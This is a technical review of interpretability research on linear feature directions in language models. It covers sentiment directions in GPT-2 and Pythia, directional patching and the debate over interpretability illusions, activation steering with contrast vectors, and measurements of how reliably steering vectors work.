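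A vector fitted to a few dozen adjectives in one template can therefore pick out emotional words in very different text. But the test covers only one token in 500. Many of those tokens may be the training adjectives or close synonyms, which a simple word list would also find. The researchers made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels. The ranking of the methods probably means little, because the probe and the mean difference scored nine points apart even though their directions differ by only 8 degrees.

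Most tokens between the two extremes were neutral, which complicates the idea that sentiment lies along a single line. Suppose neutral words have the activation (0, 0), positive words (1, 1) and negative words (−1, 1). The first number measures sentiment and the second measures whether the word is emotional. Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives (2, 0), but subtracting the neutral mean from the positive mean gives (1, 1). The direction of "positive sentiment" therefore depends on whether positive words are compared with negative or neutral ones.

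Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotional words in general. They point out that the same plane can be described with an emotion axis x and a sentiment axis y, or with a positive direction x + y and a negative direction x − y, so they think the question of whether sentiment has one direction or two is not well defined. They also suspect that the sentiment direction could be split into several more specific ones, or that it is only the main component shared by several directions used for different sentiment tasks.

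### Negation

In "You never fail", the word "never" changes what "fail" contributes to the sentence but not its token, so a list of positive and negative words can't explain a change in its activation. Tigges and colleagues used the sentiment direction from GPT-2 small's first layer to track such words through the model. When the text negated "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain", their activations started on the negative side of this direction and moved to the positive side after a few layers.

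They repeated this with 27 negated phrases, comparing layers 1 and 10. The share of words that crossed from one side of the average to the other was 89% with the mean difference, 78% with PCA, 96% with K-means and DAS, and 100% with the probe. The median size of the change ranged from 44% for PCA to 107% for DAS. These sizes are hard to interpret because activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, but the change of side is clear.

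The same phrases without negation would be a useful control. If "fail" also moved towards the positive side in "You always fail", something other than negation would be responsible. Tigges and colleagues made a similar comparison for a single neuron (a unit inside an MLP) in layer 3. The neuron responds to "hesitate" after a negation and adds a vector with an unusually large component along the sentiment direction. They traced part of its input to an attention head in layer 1 that attends from "hesitate" to "not" in "I would not hesitate", but not from "hesitate" to "always" in "I would always hesitate". Another neuron, in layer 6, responds to "but" after "not bad". Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, but the examples show how GPT-2 could use earlier words to change a word's sentiment.

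### Swapping one component

To test whether the direction affects the models' predictions, Tigges and colleagues used *directional patching*, a variant of a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. They run the model on two prompts that differ in sentiment and save the activations. They then run it on the first prompt again, but replace its activation x with

x′ = x − (x · d)d + (y · d)d

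where y is the activation for the other prompt at the same layer and position, and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. This replaces the component of x along d and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. If x = (3, 5), y = (−1, 4) and d = (1, 0), the new activation is (−1, 5). The model then continues from there.

In the genre experiments, Jorgensen added a mean-difference vector scaled by up to 180. Directional patching instead sets the activation's component along the direction to a value that a real text produced, which makes it a better test of how the model uses the direction. The patched activation may still combine components in a way that no text does, and a patch can sometimes change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

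To measure the effect of patching, Tigges and colleagues take the average score of next tokens like "great" and subtract the average score of those like "terrible". On their scale, 0% means that patching left this difference unchanged, and 100% means that patching moved it to its value for the opposite prompt. At about 50%, the two sets of words have equal average scores.

In GPT-2 small, nine attention heads account for most of the model's performance on the film-review template. Patching these heads only along the sentiment direction, at the adjective and the verb, moved the output by 54.8% and reversed the prediction for 58.3% of prompts. Patching them in all directions at the same positions moved the output by 75% and reversed 97% of predictions. One direction out of 768 therefore produced almost three-quarters of the change in output available at those positions.

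They also steered GPT-2 small by adding negative multiples of the direction to its first layer while it continued an enthusiastic review. The continuations became steadily more negative as the multiple decreased, and were extremely negative by −17. The test used only one prompt, but the gradual change fits the idea of a single scale from positive to negative.

### From the template to real reviews

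Tigges and colleagues then tested Pythia-1.4b on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews that people labeled by sentiment. They kept the phrases that the model classified correctly and formed 460 pairs, each with two phrases of opposite sentiment and the same number of tokens. The directions still came from the template. The table gives the best layer for each method.

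| Direction | Effect on template | Effect on real reviews | Predictions reversed on real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Every method found a direction that did far better than a random one on the real reviews, so the template and the reviews must have something in common along these directions. Replacing every token's whole activation at one layer would have an effect of exactly 100%, because everything after that layer would be the same as for the other review. Patching only the mean-difference direction produces about a quarter of that effect, so most of the difference between a good review and a bad one depends on something other than that direction.

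Part of the drop may come from how the reviews were paired. Prompts from the template have their sentiment words in the same positions, but reviews usually don't. Patching can therefore copy the positive value of "superb" in one review to "the" in another, where later attention heads may ignore it. Tigges and colleagues paired reviews with the same number of tokens to reduce this problem, but that doesn't align the words.

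Reviews also express sentiment without using adjectives like those on the list, as when a critic dismisses a film by saying that the audience left early. If Pythia-1.4b represents this kind of criticism along a somewhat different direction, a vector from "awful" and "dreadful" will miss part of it. Fitting a direction to half of the reviews and testing it on the other half would help separate the two explanations. If the fitted direction did much better than 47%, that would suggest that sentiment in reviews has a direction slightly different from the template's.

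When Tigges and colleagues let DAS learn two dimensions from the template instead of one, the effect on reviews fell from 47.0% to 42.8%. With three, it fell to 35.9%. The extra dimensions seem to capture peculiarities of the template. In GPT-2 small, too, more dimensions improved the result on the template but not on sentences about a character's mood.

DAS has the highest scores partly because it optimises the effect on the output, whereas the mean difference only describes how the activations differ. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit its dataset and produce unusual activations. Its score of 109.8% on the template is a reason for caution, because swapping one component changed the output more than swapping whole activations would. But DAS wasn't fitted to the reviews, so its score of 47.0% there can't come from overfitting to them.

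These results are evidence that different texts partly share a sentiment direction, but they don't justify treating the mean difference from one template as the sentiment direction for all text, even within a single model.

### Removing the direction, and what commas store

The simplest form of directional ablation sets the component along d to zero:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

If positive texts have a component of 12 along d and negative texts have 8, setting the component to zero puts it far outside the normal range. A drop in performance could then come from the unusual activation as well as the lost information. Setting the component to the average, 10, avoids this problem.

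Tigges and colleagues tested ablation on Pythia-2.8b, using real reviews that contain at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they ablated the DAS direction at every token and layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Ablating a few random directions instead changed the results by less than 1%.

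Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the accuracy above chance and nearly half of the total loss. A comma is the same token in a positive review and a negative one, so any information about sentiment in its activation must come from the text before it. The direction therefore doesn't only reflect which word the model is reading.

Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, only slightly more than ablating the sentiment direction alone. So nearly all the information at the commas that is useful for this task seems to lie along that direction. This is the study's best evidence for a direction, though it comes from a Pythia model many times larger than GPT-2 small.

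In another experiment on Pythia-2.8b, Tigges and colleagues wrote short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict whether one of them would feel excited or nervous about a gala. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed and patched the information that attention heads read from particular tokens. Patching the phrases about loving or hating parties and their commas changed the output by 75%. Patching only the words before the commas changed it by 38%, and patching only the commas changed it by 37%.

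Punctuation mattered more when the question came later. With no extra text, patching the full stops after these phrases had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens added after each phrase, the ratio was 1.15. Tigges and colleagues call this the "summarization motif", because the model collects information about a phrase at a later token and reads it from there. These patches replaced everything the heads read from a token, so they show where the information is but not whether it lies along one direction.

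GPT-2 small does something similar on the film-review template. Two attention heads in layer 7 copy information about the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 read it there. The effects are smaller than at Pythia's commas. The two layer 7 heads account for shifts of 7% and 4% in the output.

The random directions in the ablation test are a weak control, because a random direction usually accounts for only a tiny part of an activation. In Pythia-2.8b, where each activation has 2,560 numbers, it accounts for about 0.04% of the squared length on average. Removing almost any direction along which activations vary a lot would do more damage than removing a random one.

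Khan and colleagues used a stricter control in their Qwen models. They removed the seven-dimensional space spanned by their eight emotion vectors and measured accuracy on 600 tweets. In the smaller model, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 77.8%, while removing random seven-dimensional spaces lowered it by 0.8 points. But removing the emotion space also changed the activations about six times as much as removing a random one, measured by squared length. When they removed only enough of the emotion space to match the size of the random change, accuracy fell 2.4 points more than with the random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews, the difference was at most 0.7 points and not significant after correction for multiple tests. Pythia's 38-point loss is much larger, but nobody has shown how much of it would remain under the same control.

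### Words in early layers and context in later ones

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) used patching to locate where GPT-2 small processes sentiment. He replaced whole activations, one layer at a time, with those from a sentence of different sentiment, then measured the effect with a linear probe that read sentiment from the final layer with 95% accuracy. The results therefore concern information available to the probe and don't directly show what GPT-2 would write next.

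In the first experiment, the two sentences differed in a single sentiment word, such as "wonderful" or "terrible". Patching had its largest effects in layers 0 to 3, where they were stronger at the sentiment word than elsewhere and varied little between contexts. The second experiment used 8,000 pairs to study context changes such as negation and sarcasm. In one kind of pair, "haunting" described either a horror film or a romantic comedy. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. Hatua had expected the middle layers to account for the most, and concluded that GPT-2 detects the sentiment of words in its early layers and integrates their context in its late layers.

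This pattern may partly result from how patching works. At layer 0, all the information about a word is at its own token. Attention heads then copy it to other tokens, so patching the original token in a later layer has less effect even if GPT-2 still uses the word's sentiment. Patching the tokens the probe reads has more effect in later layers. In the last layer, it replaces much of the probe's input, so the effect should be large for almost any difference between the two sentences.

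Some of the results point to this problem. In the experiment on context, several kinds of pair only replace one sentiment word with another, such as "incredible" with "abysmal". These pairs had their largest effect in layer 11, although in the first experiment the effect of such replacements appeared in layers 0 to 3. The analysis is also inconsistent, since Hatua describes 14 kinds of pair but counts 15 in the results, and lists one kind as peaking both early and late.

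GPT-2 small has neurons that respond to negation in layers 3, 5 and 6, among others, which suggests that the model starts to combine words with their context well before layer 8. Hatua's own results fit this, since the middle layers account for a substantial share of the effect. In both studies, sentiment is present at individual words from the start and context changes it afterwards. Since Hatua patched whole activations, his experiments don't test whether early and late layers use the same direction, or any direction at all.

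### The same event in different tones

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether sentiment has the same direction in different styles of writing. They used GPT-4o to write texts describing 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad version in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), making 3,536 texts in total. The study used versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters, not GPT-2.

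For each event and style, they subtracted the activation for the bad version from the activation for the good one. If sentiment has a direction, all these differences should be parallel.

Du and colleagues averaged the differences for 155 events to get a shared direction and tested it on 33 others. The average difference for the new events, computed separately for tone and audience, had a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared direction. But for a single pair of texts, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

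These figures are compatible because averaging cancels whatever varies from one event to the next. Suppose the shared direction makes up 20% of each difference's squared length and the rest is unrelated between events. The averages would have a similarity of about 0.93 if the rest were the same in every style, and 0.98 if it also varied independently between styles. The observed similarities fall within this range, so they are good evidence for a stable average, but they don't show that individual differences are parallel. The shared direction makes up 17% to 30% of the squared length, which puts a typical difference about 57 to 65 degrees away from it.

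The remainder could reflect only the events, since a clear notice and a confusing one differ in more than sentiment. To check this, Du and colleagues removed the shared direction and assigned each remaining difference to whichever of the four tones had the nearest average remainder in the training events. As a control, they shuffled the tone labels within each event, which kept the texts the same but broke their link with tone. Accuracy with the real labels was 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results for tone, and 5 to 33 points above it for audience.

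The direction of the shift from bad to good must depend on tone. A constant contribution from tone can't explain this result, because it cancels when one formal text is subtracted from another. A change in the shift's strength can't explain it either, because that difference would disappear when the shared direction is removed. The result therefore contradicts the simplest additive model, in which sentiment adds a multiple of the same vector whatever the tone.

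The shuffled labels control for the event but not for the choice of words. In the dataset, a formal complaint describes a change as "inadequately communicated", while a casual one uses the phrase "confusing message". Because the words for praise and blame vary with tone, the models may represent those words differently without representing sentiment itself differently for each tone. Replacing the most distinctive words, as Scherbakov and colleagues did with their stories, would show how much of the effect depends on vocabulary.

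Du and colleagues found that the part of the activations that depends on tone occupies few dimensions. Four tone averages can differ along at most three dimensions, and the two main dimensions contained 92% to 95% of the variation between the averages. When the researchers removed all three from the test differences, their measures of tone fell to 46% to 54% of the original values. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect, and removing dimensions found with shuffled labels left the measures at 97% to 98%. These tests used saved activations, so they don't show whether the models use the tone dimensions when generating text.

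Du and colleagues also steered Llama's writing towards a different tone. In a blind comparison, GPT-4o chose the steered text over the controls as the better match for the target tone 92.8% of the time, and 150 of 152 steered texts kept the requested sentiment. The steering vectors were strong, at 78% of the length of an average activation. Each vector was the average effect of a tone over good and bad versions, which is exactly the part of tone that cancels in the differences between good and bad texts. The result therefore shows that one can change tone in Llama without reversing sentiment, as the additive model would predict. It does not test whether Llama uses the smaller changes in the sentiment direction from one tone to another.

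## The order of two names, and a patching test that can mislead

Changing an activation along some direction can change GPT-2's output even if GPT-2 doesn't use that direction when it processes ordinary text. Experiments on the order of two names, a simpler feature than sentiment, show this.

This section uses the task on which Rai and colleagues grouped prompts. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". The feature is whether the name to predict comes first, as it does here, or second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The two versions contain the same words and end in the same token, so neither vocabulary nor the last token can explain a difference between their final activations.

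In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which parts of GPT-2 small do this task. After earlier attention heads detect the repeated name, four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) add a signal to the last token's activation that makes later heads attend less to that name. The signal mostly identifies the name by its position, first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then attend to the other name and copy it to the last token. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

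### Two routes to one direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, asked whether the signal about name order lies along one direction. They ran GPT-2 small on one version of a sentence and patched in the last token's activation, or one component of it, from the other version. The right answer is "Mary" in both versions. A successful patch carries the order signal across, so the copying heads attend to the wrong position and GPT-2 predicts "John".

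Makelov and colleagues used two methods to find a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. First, they computed how three copying heads' attention to each name depends on the activation, and took the direction that most changes the difference in attention between the two names. Second, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), as in the sentiment experiments, which relies only on the model's final predictions. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They also applied DAS to the 3,072 numbers inside the layer 8 MLP.

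The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the difference between GPT-2's scores for the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the two names would have equal scores on average.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Share of prompts where GPT-2 predicted the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
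| Residual stream, attention direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |

The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were not in the training set, so the directions don't depend on particular words. Makelov and colleagues also checked which parts of the model write along the DAS direction in the residual stream. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified had outputs along this direction that changed with the order of the names. This is unusually complete evidence for a direction in GPT-2, because it covers where the signal comes from, which heads read it and how it affects the output.

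Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased GPT-2's preference for the right name, but replacing only one component of that activation cut the preference by almost half.

### How a patch can create an effect

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the right name comes first and −1 if it comes second. The second is 0 in every text, so the activation is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Later layers don't use the first number, and the output equals the second, so it is 0 for both orders.

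Now patch the second text along d = (1, 1)/√2, using the value from the first text. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), its component along d is √2, and the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, although neither text produces a 1. Patching only the first number would have no effect because nothing uses it, and patching only the second would have no effect because it is the same in both texts. Replacing the whole activation wouldn't change the output either.

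More generally, if Δ is the difference between two activations and w is the gradient of the output, a patch along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by about

(Δ · d)(w · d)

The first factor measures how much the texts differ along d, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to d. A direction can get the first factor from one component and the second from an unrelated one. Makelov and colleagues call the first component *disconnected*, because it doesn't affect the output, and the second *dormant*, because it could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. They prove that mixing the two in equal parts gives the largest effect.

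GPT-2 small multiplies the 3,072 numbers inside each MLP by a matrix to get 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the outputs. The DAS direction in the layer 8 MLP had a disconnected part of length 0.65 and a remaining part of length 0.75, close to the predicted equal mixture. The disconnected part also separated the two name orders much better than the remaining part did.

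To test this explanation, Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the MLP direction and patched along what was left. The effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For the DAS direction in the residual stream, they removed the part that the three copying heads cannot read, and the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The difference between the MLP and the residual stream persisted when they patched 100 dimensions instead of one.

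They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones when finding and applying the patch, and DAS found a direction with a larger effect than the original. The effect therefore requires only that the MLP lie between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, not that the MLP has learned anything about name order.

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. DAS found directions in MLP layers that could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the disconnected part eliminated the effect, and replacing the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. A researcher who looked only at the successful patch might have concluded that the layer stores the tower's location.

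### A reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", though their own experiment gave nearly the same numbers as Makelov et al.'s. Patching along a DAS direction produced the intended prediction about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They count 4% as a failure to find anything, so by their standard the MLP direction would not have misled anyone.

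They also criticise the measure based on score differences. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the preference without changing the model's behaviour. That is a fair warning about percentages, but it doesn't describe this experiment, where the average score difference was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of it would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads write and read the signal, so a single component could matter even if it can't reverse a prediction on its own.

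The most technical objection concerns the test that removes the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues use the example of a network that turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Patching along (0, 0, 1) changes the output completely, but so does patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two numbers. Wu and colleagues apply the test to the genuine direction, (0, 0, 1). Without its disconnected part it becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect. The test would reject a direction that both sides consider genuine.

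That calculation uses (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector removes the loss, since the patch then keeps 100% of the effect, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. The misleading direction also keeps 100%, so the test can't distinguish the two here. This network outputs a single number, so it has only one direction without a disconnected part, and both candidates reduce to it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

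Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may do nothing except produce one particular answer. The experiment on names avoids this problem because it tested on new sentences.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as an explanation. In the example with two numbers, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 1 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −1. One could therefore say that the activation contains two signals about name order that cancel, rather than none. Wu and colleagues see such cases as facts about how networks represent information, and would treat well-supported ones as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for any given MLP, but find it implausible as a general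 account because nearly every MLP between a writing head and a reading head would have to contain two strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

The choice of words matters less if the question is only which directions GPT-2 uses when it reads ordinary text. The MLP as a whole doesn't pass on a signal that helps to reverse the names, and the patch works by producing a combination that the texts don't produce.

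### The residual stream is safer, but not safe

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, since every update to a token passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces whose contents are as independent as possible, so that combining parts of two activations is less likely to produce an unnatural activation.

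Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat the dormant component as one case of a wider problem. They found that patching along mean differences, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and DAS all produced activations outside the natural range. They consider this harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but "pernicious" if it activates pathways that normal inputs leave inactive. Whether it matters depends on the claim, because a patch can show that a direction can control the output without showing that the model normally uses it. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 reply.

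More recent measurements show that the problem also occurs in the residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS directions with whole activations at 18,221 combinations of layer, sentence region and task in six small models, including GPT-2 small. The DAS direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, it changed the output even though replacing the whole activation did not significantly change it in the expected way, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

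Many of these patches worked by changing attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept later attention weights fixed, 75% of the summed effect at the 4,300 places disappeared. This helps explain why the residual stream offers less protection than one might expect. All information at the last token has to pass through that token's activation, but later heads might not attend to an earlier token until a patch makes them.

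The direction that Makelov and colleagues validated reduced the model's preference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% for the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular components approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a component can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. DAS favours such components because it is trained to produce large effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. So the 140.7% isn't evidence that DAS isolated name order especially cleanly. It also doesn't show that the direction is spurious, since the whole activation has a large effect too and the heads that write and read the signal are known.

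### Applying the test to genre and sentiment

A causal effect strengthens the case for a feature's direction only if ordinary activations vary along that direction with the feature and the direction lies on a path that the model uses. Steering alone shows neither of these things. It adds a vector regardless of how the texts differ, so its effect depends on w · d but not on Δ · d. Steering along a dormant direction can therefore work even if activations don't vary along it from text to text.

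Mean-difference directions, like those for genre, have an advantage over DAS here because the average activations of the two sets of texts necessarily differ along them. If every pair of texts differed by a multiple of the mean difference, then d would be parallel to Δ, and (Δ · d)(w · d) would equal Δ · w, the approximate effect of replacing the whole activation. In that case, patching along d could not create an effect from a dormant component. Tanyel and Ayvaz left the name task out of this comparison and found that patching along mean differences produced 88% of the summed effect of replacing whole activations. Patching along the direction halfway between the mean difference and the average gradient produced 211%.

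Real pairs of texts don't differ by exact multiples of one vector, so this protection is only approximate. A mean difference can also consist largely of information that later layers ignore. It would then separate the texts well but have little effect on the output.

To test whether GPT-2 uses a fantasy direction, one could replace a sports story's component along the mean difference with the value from a fantasy story and compare the result with replacing the whole activation. One could also look for the attention heads that write and read that component. Jorgensen's classifier shows that activations vary along a fantasy direction, and his steering experiments show that adding genre vectors changes the output, but neither identifies the path by which GPT-2 itself would use these directions. The sentiment experiments come closer to identifying such a path because they used patching along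 a direction in the attention heads responsible for most of the model's performance on the film-review template.

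## Prompt pairs, and how far single examples agree with their average

If a feature has a direction, it should shift each text's activation in the same way, not just the average. The simplest way to look for this shift is to take the difference between two prompts' activations and add it to the activations for another text. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted GPT-2 XL's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model continued "I hate you because". GPT-2 XL wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" instead of an insult.

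### Steering with one pair

Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt with spaces so that both have the same number of tokens. They run the model on each prompt and, at a chosen layer, subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each token position. They multiply the result by a coefficient c and add it to the activations at the first few tokens of a new prompt. With only one pair, the vector also includes any differences between "Love" and "Hate" other than sentiment.

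Turner and colleagues' most detailed measurements use a vector for weddings, the activation for "weddings" minus the activation for a space. They added it at layer 16 with c = 1 and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity fell to 0.875 of its normal value on sentences about weddings and hardly changed on other sentences (0.994). Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 on wedding sentences and 1.132 on the others, so the vector does something different from adding a word to the prompt. The vector made "bride" about five times as likely on average, but it also doubled the probability of the unrelated tokens "OG" and "08". Turner and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL stores these tokens in superposition with weddings.

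With the vector added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2 XL's continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Vectors for other topics, except "art", made the model write about those topics 5 to 20% more often.

The printed examples of steering look more impressive than these figures because Turner and colleagues tried many pairs and show the best of three continuations for each. They also list failures, such as "Love" minus a space, which did not make the model more loving. They take this as a sign that the contrast with "Hate" matters, but they tested the pair at layer 10 and report that the love vector works best at layer 6.

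Some of the vectors are much longer than the activations they are added to. Turner and colleagues multiplied "Anger" minus "Calm" by 10, which made it nearly ten times as long. After LayerNorm, the vector makes up about 90% of the next layer's input at the tokens where it is added. A random vector of the same length changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but the text stayed coherent and didn't become angry, so disruption alone doesn't explain the anger.

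Turner and colleagues conclude that the direction for love and hate "stays approximately the *same* across a broad class of inputs". Their experiments support the weaker claim that adding one vector to several prompts changes GPT-2 XL's output in a similar way each time. They don't show that the model's activations on other loving and hateful texts differ by that vector.

Steering also doesn't require a very exact direction. Turner and colleagues added only the first 1,120 of the wedding vector's 1,600 entries, and for one prompt this produced more wedding words than the full vector. If a vector's squared length is spread evenly over its entries, keeping 70% of them gives a cosine similarity of √0.7, or 0.84, with the original, so a vector about 33 degrees off can steer just as well. Turner and colleagues had expected that removing half of the entries would leave a vector pointing in a very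 different direction.

Turner and colleagues measured how often the love vector worked on larger models. When Llama 3 8B continued negative film reviews, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 41.7% to 66.9%. About a third were still not positive, so a vector that works on average can fail on many individual texts.

### Measuring agreement

Most later work averages the differences from many pairs. In *Contrastive Activation Addition*, a method by Nina Rimsky and colleagues, each pair is the same multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To find a direction for short-sightedness, the researcher appends the letter of the short-sighted answer, records the activation at that letter, and subtracts the activation for the other letter. The steering vector s is the average of these differences over hundreds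 of questions.

*Directional agreement* is the cosine similarity between one pair's difference Δᵢ and the average difference s:

agreement of pair i = (Δᵢ · s) / (|Δᵢ| |s|)

Two sets of pairs can have the same average but very different agreement:

| Set | Differences | Average | Agreement of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |
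| Second | (7, 4), (7, −4), (−1, 4), (−1, −4) | (3, 0) | 0.87, 0.87, −0.24, −0.24 |

Suppose we add (3, 0) to the activation for the unwanted answer in each pair. In the first set, this reduces the distance to the other activation from 3.2 to 1. In the last two pairs of the second set, it increases the distance from 4.1 to 5.7. The steering vector is the same in both cases, so we could not detect the problem by examining it. The split-half check used for story vectors could not detect it either, because with enough pairs both averages would be stable.

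Even unrelated differences agree somewhat with their average, because each one contributes to it. For n unrelated differences of equal length, the agreement is about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.32 for 10. With a single pair it is always 1, so measuring agreement for a vector like "Love" minus "Hate" requires more pairs.

### How often steering goes the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the averaging method on 40 datasets, most of them about a behaviour or opinion that a chatbot might express. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which are much larger than GPT-2 and, unlike GPT-2, were trained to follow instructions. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one, and measured how fast this difference grew as they increased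 the steering coefficient.

The effect of steering varied widely between questions. In several datasets, steering made the wanted answer less likely for almost half of the questions. A vector with no consistent effect would do about the same, so this doesn't mean that the vector encodes the opposite behaviour.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test with the same Llama model on 36 datasets, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 other questions to test it. Steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. If the effects in a dataset follow a bell curve and a third are negative, their standard deviation is about 2.3 times their average.

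Some of this variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that each letter was the wanted answer equally often, but many vectors still worked better for one letter than for the other. Suppose a vector raises the score of the wanted behaviour by 1 and the score of A relative to B by 1.5. The effect is then 2.5 when the wanted answer is A and −0.5 when it is B, so the average effect is 1 even though half of the answers move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found two clusters of effects in some datasets. The letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

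### What agreement predicts

Braun and colleagues found that datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, also divides the length of each difference by the length of the average. The ratio was typically about 2 in the datasets that were easiest to steer and above 4 in the hardest.

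These ratios give a rough estimate of the agreement itself. Since s is the average of the differences, s · s is the average of Δᵢ · s, and dividing by |s| gives

|s| = average of |Δᵢ| × (agreement of pair i)

If all the differences are about the same length, the average agreement is the inverse of the ratio. That gives about 0.5 for the best datasets and less than 0.25 for the worst. Even where steering works well, a typical difference is about 60 degrees from the average, so only a quarter of its squared length lies along the average. Du and colleagues found a similar share for sentiment.

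Class separation also predicted steering success. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two class averages, and divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a class:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the projected activations for the wanted and unwanted answers, and var₊ and var₋ are their variances. Steering was more reliable when d′ was high and the classes hardly overlapped than when d′ was low and they overlapped heavily. Braun also fitted linear classifiers, which separated the classes completely even in datasets that were hard to steer. This separation is not evidence of a direction, because he projected the same 1,000 activations he had used for fitting, and a hyperplane in Llama's 4,096 dimensions can separate almost any 1,000 points.

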